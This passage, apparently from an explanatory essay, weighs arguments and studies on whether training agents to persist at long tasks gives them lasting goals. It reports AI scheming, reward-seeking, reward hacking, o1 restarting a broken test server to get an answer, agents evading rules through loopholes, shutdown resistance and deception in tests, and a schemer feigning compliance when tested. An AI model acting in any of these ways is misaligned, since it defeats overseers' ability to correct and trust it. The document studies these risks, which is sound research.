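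A cap also ends useful persistence. If each new approach to a hard problem has an independent 5 per cent chance of working, an agent allowed ten tries will succeed about 40 per cent of the time, and one allowed fifty about 92 per cent. The cap stops an agent that could still succeed just as it stops one working on an impossible task. During training, it would also cut off long attempts that would eventually succeed and could teach an agent to recover from setbacks.

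## Does persistence at tasks amount to having goals?

An agent that finds an emergency route for a blocked payment is working to complete the payment. That target was assigned to it and lasts only as long as the job. A lasting goal would carry over from one job to the next and affect what the agent did when nobody had asked it for anything. Nearly all the evidence on persistence concerns assigned targets, but the main fears about advanced AI are about lasting goals. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether training agents to pursue assigned targets also gives them lasting goals.

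### Steering past obstacles

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that being good at long tasks and wanting things are nearly the same fact. He uses "wanting" in what he calls the behaviourist sense, in which an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever is going on inside it. For example, we might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and a chess program that wins however its opponent plays already has some of it.

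To succeed at long tasks in the real world, an agent must keep returning to its original target after surprises that could divert it. Suppose a project has 20 setbacks, each with a 10 per cent chance of sending the agent after some other target. The agent would still be pursuing the original target at the end in only about 12 per cent of attempts. If the chance per setback were 1 per cent, it would be about 82 per cent of attempts.

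Soares calls the claim almost tautological, and that is its main weakness. If doing a long task means reaching an outcome despite obstacles, then anything that does long tasks wants things by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The claim is substantive only for tasks that might not require overcoming obstacles in this way. One commenter accepted it for plans that events can disrupt but doubted that it applied to design work.

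Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in 2025 in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They say an AI could possibly cure Alzheimer's disease without a strong tendency to persist, if the cure turned out to be a simple drug. They think cancer is more likely to need an AI that understands human biology deeply, and ageing more likely still to need one that is dogged and strategic. They argue that AIs will become more driven as companies push for such results.

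Yudkowsky and Soares say this has already begun, citing OpenAI's model o1. During a security test, the server that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model restarted it with a command that printed the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general rather than to hack. The incident is a good example of persistence towards an assigned target, but it is a single case, with no comparison to a model trained on easier puzzles. It also doesn't show that o1 was pursuing anything beyond the answer it had been asked for.

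### A target that nobody chose

Soares's second claim, for which he says he gives even less argument, is that an AI may end up wanting a different outcome from the one it was trained to produce. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but the desires it gave them were for hot meals, sharp axes and admiring friends. Those desires served reproduction well enough until people invented birth control.

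Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example about an AI on another page of the supplement, which discusses why an AI's aims might differ from its training target. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red may have come to prefer red barns, smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour if the AI became much more capable or had no barn to paint.

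The page also reports an informal online poll that asked people whether they would pay $1 to have a million children around the world each born with one of the payer's chromosomes, the genetic equivalent of about 21,700 children. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9 per cent said no. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the result too seriously, because the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

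The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes the comparison with evolution in a review of the book's central argument, written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He argues that evolution could not have given early humans a desire for genetic fitness itself, because they had no concept of it. A language model learns what "helpful" and "honest" mean from human text before RL begins, so training can attach its motivations to those concepts. Carlsmith grants that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but thinks having the concept early makes the intended motivation more likely.

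The second claim matters more for safety than the first. It is also harder to test, because an AI that paints barns for the wrong reason behaves the same as one that paints them for the right reason until its circumstances change.

### Answering a question or pursuing an aim

In the discussion under Soares's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system can be good at answering "Which action would lead to the most X?" without wanting X, and would answer just as well if asked about Y instead. Christiano pointed out that language models already adjust their suggestions when obstacles appear, so by Soares's definition they already want things. But a user can change what the model wants in this sense by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI danger depend on wants that people cannot control or test for, and Christiano accused Soares of switching from one meaning to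 the other.

Soares gave a partial answer in an earlier comment. A complete plan for a research project would need a branch for every possible result. If each of twelve experiments has three possible results, the plan has 531,441 branches, and each might require rethinking the whole problem. A single question at the start therefore isn't enough, and it is far more practical to keep a reasoner running that works through the results as they arrive.

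Another participant replied that someone could ask again after every result. The person, the software and the model together would then steer towards the outcome, while the model only answered the latest question. Companies work like this when a manager cares about next year's results and an employee does what the manager asks today. Developers might also train an agent for a six-month project by having people rate each hour of its work. Such an agent might aim to please the raters and not care how the project turned out.

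These replies show that a system can succeed at long-term tasks without every part of it having a lasting goal. They were strongest in 2023, when most AI agents were language models inside a hand-written loop of prompts. The participant who compared agents with employees conceded that the comparison would fail if an agent's abilities came mainly from RL rather than from imitating people or from the surrounding software. Developers have since come to rely much more on RL.

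A different commenter turned the disagreement into a bet, predicting that AIs would do long tasks, such as writing a novel, without general goals that carry across situations. The commenter gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 AI novels would win at least half of blind comparisons with novels picked at random from an American bookshop. If that happened, the commenter gave an 85 per cent chance that AIs "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. The first prediction is easy to score, but the second is not, because nobody in the discussion managed to define "tool-like". Someone replied that a definition would need new science, while the commenter thought a survey of AI researchers would be enough.

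Another commenter accepted that AIs which can do long tasks will want things, but treated whether people can see and control those wants as a separate question. On this view, Soares is right that wanting is correlated with the ability to do long tasks, and Christiano is right about what makes wanting dangerous. The commenter placed much of their hope in models that reason in readable text, which would let people check what an agent wanted. They added that heavy use of RL might make wants harder to see.

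Christiano also offered a rival explanation for why a system would come to want things. He expects a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of contexts to tend to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. On this view, the variety of training matters more than the length of the tasks.

### What reward leaves behind

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues almost the opposite about reward. He says it "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent, a view close to Ringer's account of selection. If a robot earns reward for picking up rubbish, training strengthens whatever helped it recognise rubbish, approach it and put it away. The robot ends up with habits and aims that concern rubbish, but it need not value the reward itself.

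How far Turner's argument holds depends on the algorithm. According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of RL methods. If an agent is built to predict the reward of each course of action and pick the highest, it is aiming at predicted reward. REINFORCE and GRPO contain no such search, so the argument applies to them more directly, though a network trained with them could still learn to reason about its reward.

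There is now evidence that some models seek reward. In a 2026 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, define reward-seeking as forming a picture of the grader and acting on what it seems to reward. They gave models invented documents about what a grader preferred and measured how far the models' behaviour moved towards that preference. The average shift was 33 per cent for the public model gpt-oss-120b and 86 per cent for a version trained to reward-hack. In another model, a later training checkpoint was much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences than an earlier one. The researchers conclude that RL can increase reward-seeking as training goes on.

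A model that had only acquired habits would ignore information about its grader, just as an agent acting out of inertia ignores a change of task. These results therefore count against the strongest reading of Turner's claim, but they don't show what the model's final goal is. OpenAI notes that a reward-seeker might pursue approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. A model might also treat a grader's preferences as evidence of what its users want, which would be closer to obedience.

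Turner now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that models will aim at reward directly. But he argues that reward hacking alone doesn't prove that a model seeks reward, because a robot could learn a particular cheat as a habit.

### Three motives with the same score

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) put these possibilities into one framework in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. A motivation gains influence in training to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. Three quite different kinds can do equally well. For the robot that hunts for keys, they would look like this:

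- A fitness-seeker finds keys because doing so earns reward, or because it makes developers more likely to keep and use the robot.
- A schemer has some long-term aim of its own, and finds keys so that it will still be around to pursue it.
- A "kludge" is a bundle of narrower motives, such as a liking for drawers and an avoidance of rooms already searched, which together happen to produce high reward.

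As with the CoinRun agent, the three mechanisms earn the same reward while they behave identically, so which is most likely depends on other factors. Mallen and Shlegeris list several factors that conflict. A single general aim may take fewer weights to store than a bundle. There are many possible long-term aims, which makes schemers more likely. But a schemer has to do extra reasoning to get from its aim to the current task, which makes the other two more likely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cites the lack of this extra reasoning as one reason to expect reward-seeking. The habits a model learned from human text also survive RL to some extent.

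The framework applies most directly to harder training when tasks are unfamiliar. An agent facing a new kind of task may have no narrow motive that fits, but it may still be able to work out what would score well. RL then strengthens the general motive that led it to the answer. This resembles the argument that unfamiliar trips favour a map over memorised routes, except that it concerns motives instead of knowledge.

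Training an agent in a wider range of situations may not be enough to give it general motives, because the variety has to be in what earns reward. If developers train an agent on 10,000 coding tasks and grade every one by running tests, the single motive "make the tests pass" is enough for all of them, however long or strange they are. Mallen and Shlegeris think it quite possible that developers use so few kinds of grading that an agent with one motive for each kind would earn nearly the maximum reward. If so, making tasks harder would do little to replace narrow motives with general ones.

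The framework has gaps, and the later post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges some of them. The most important gap is that an agent might change its own motivations by reflecting on them.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns from text to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The model's motives would then be roughly the Assistant's. If they are right, RL on hard tasks might make the Assistant more like a diligent employee, whose persistence comes with the other traits such employees have in human writing. The model would then be less likely to have strange aims, though it could still have bad human ones.

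The behavior of Claude 3 Opus hints that lasting aims need not come from long tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris note that the model rarely schemed overall, but sometimes did so to protect values related to animal welfare and, in other contexts, to protect its harmlessness. Anthropic released it in early 2024, before the company began selling models that reason at length. These values went beyond any single assignment but appeared only in certain contexts, so they fall between an assigned target and a goal that operates everywhere.

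### Pursuing an outcome because someone asked

Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that advanced AIs may have strange motives, but disagrees with them about whether strange motives lead to disaster. He says their argument relies on AIs caring about long-term outcomes, and he distinguishes two ways an AI might come to care about them.

An AI might acquire ambitious preferences by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have a large mix of preferences, at least one of which could always be satisfied a little more with extra resources. Carlsmith replies that it's not clear AIs will have such a mix, and that one ambitious preference doesn't determine what an agent does overall. Suppose a robot values finding a key at 10 points, and breaking into a forbidden room would raise its chance of success from 60 to 100 per cent. The break-in adds 4 points of expected value, so a 5-point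 aversion to breaking in is enough to keep the robot out. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a very capable AI could take power so easily that such aversions and the risk of failure would hardly affect its choice. Carlsmith doubts this for the AIs of the near future.

Developers might also create such an AI on purpose, because they want agents that can pursue results over months or years. Carlsmith takes this possibility more seriously, but he thinks the natural commercial product is an agent that pursues a long-term outcome because its instructions say so. He compares it to a virtuous person who works tenaciously to save children's lives because virtue requires it. The agent does steer toward the outcome, but this depends on its instructions, and another copy of the same model may get different ones. Such an agent chooses actions that follow its instructions now, rather than trying to maximise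 how much it follows instructions in the future, so it has no reason to resist a shutdown that would stop it from following any more.

A later review in the comments on Soares's post similarly argues that an agent can want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and that the second desire can outweigh the first, as it does in many people.

Carlsmith concedes that the two conflict. An agent that searches hard for ways to reach an outcome will also find ways around its own scruples, a problem known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. If there are 20 routes into the forbidden room, and the robot's aversion covers each with an independent probability of 95 per cent, the chance that it covers all of them is only 36 per cent. In *Unfinished-Bench*, the agent did something very similar when it held back from an improper payment and then made it through an emergency option. Carlsmith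 calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to refuse power, and claims only that this is more likely to work than Yudkowsky and Soares think.

Carlsmith's reading of current evidence seems right so far. Models have deceived people, resisted shutdown and broken rules in tests, but mostly to complete the task, to pursue aims stated in the prompt, or to act on recognisable values such as harmlessness. *Unfinished-Bench* fits this reading too, since agents broke a rule far less often when the user had stated it than when it appeared in a document, and a lasting drive to finish would not obviously produce that difference. Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI count every incident of strange behaviour as evidence and ignore the many cases in which models behave well in new situations. But agents with hidden aims would produce the same record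 if they were unable to pursue those aims or knew to conceal them.

### Do agents fail consistently or erratically?

An AI with a lasting wrong goal should go wrong in a consistent direction. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out in a blog post that an AI could instead go wrong by pursuing no consistent goal, as people often do, and called this being a hot mess. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure dominates as tasks get harder. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the study's senior researchers.

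They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

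For coding, they recorded which of a project's tests each attempt passed. Three invented agents, each of which fails a tenth of the tests in a set of ten, show what the measure picks up:

| Agent | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same test | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails each test at random, one time in ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Deliberately breaks one test per attempt, chosen at random | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

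The first agent may not know how to do one thing. The third consistently sabotages the task, but it gets the same score as the second, which is only careless. The score therefore doesn't show whether an agent has a wrong goal.

The main finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, across science questions, coding and multiple-choice questions about AI risk. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, though about as accurate, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The comparison doesn't show that length causes incoherence, since a confused model may both reason for longer and answer more randomly.

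Results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions their errors stayed about as inconsistent or became slightly more so. In an artificial task, the researchers trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the aim sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

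With o4-mini, averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged and left bias unchanged. If the two started equal, averaging 32 answers would lower error-incoherence from 50 to 3 per cent. An agent acting in the world usually can't average its actions, because it can't undo them, but checking and correcting its work might have a similar effect. Soares expects hard tasks to select for agents that notice surprises and return to their target, and those skills should also reduce variance.

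Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks would probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, disputed this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The paper measures incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, so an almost perfect agent can score as highly incoherent. If its variance is a thousandth and its bias a millionth, nearly all its error is variance, but this does not show that it would use power safely. RobertM also argued that the small networks in the artificial task had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they aimed at the wrong thing, and that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the main experiment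 is compatible with conclusions other than the researchers' own.

The research team accepted some of this in a reply. They said that "coherence" had been a confusing word for how consistent errors are across repeated attempts, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

The study also leaves out tasks on which training rewarded the wrong thing, the case that matters most for lasting goals. Its tasks have clear right answers, and the researchers believe the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing on them. They say that where it does, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. Results on impossible coding tasks give this some support, because GPT-5 cheated on most of one set, which is a fairly consistent way to fail. So the finding is good evidence that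 long attempts at well-specified tasks fail in varied ways, but weak evidence about whether agents have goals.

### Where the predictions differ

All sides expect agents to become more persistent at the jobs people give them, so more examples of that cannot decide between them. They disagree about what else should appear as agents get better at long tasks:

| Position | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
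| Soares | Agents steer towards outcomes that nobody assigned, and keep doing so when the instructions change |
| Christiano | Such steering depends on how many contexts an agent earned reward in, more than on how long its tasks were, and concerns reward or things that go with it |
| The commenter who offered the bet | Most persistence disappears when developers remove the prompts and software that ask for it |
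| Turner in 2022 | Agents keep doing what earned reward even if they learn that the grader now prefers something else |
| Carlsmith | Agents can pursue outcomes doggedly when told to and drop them when told to, and go wrong mainly where a rule has a loophole |
| Hägele and colleagues | An agent that fails a long task many times fails in many different ways |

Some of these views are compatible, since an agent might drop its target on request, as Carlsmith hopes, and still make erratic mistakes while pursuing it. Soares and Carlsmith disagree most about an agent whose assignment has just ended or changed. In that situation, the evidence mostly shows current models either switching to the new task or mindlessly continuing the old steps, and a lasting goal would produce neither.

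That evidence will become weaker as agents improve. A schemer, in Mallen and Shlegeris's sense, would drop its target on request whenever it suspected it was being tested, because that would help it stay in use.
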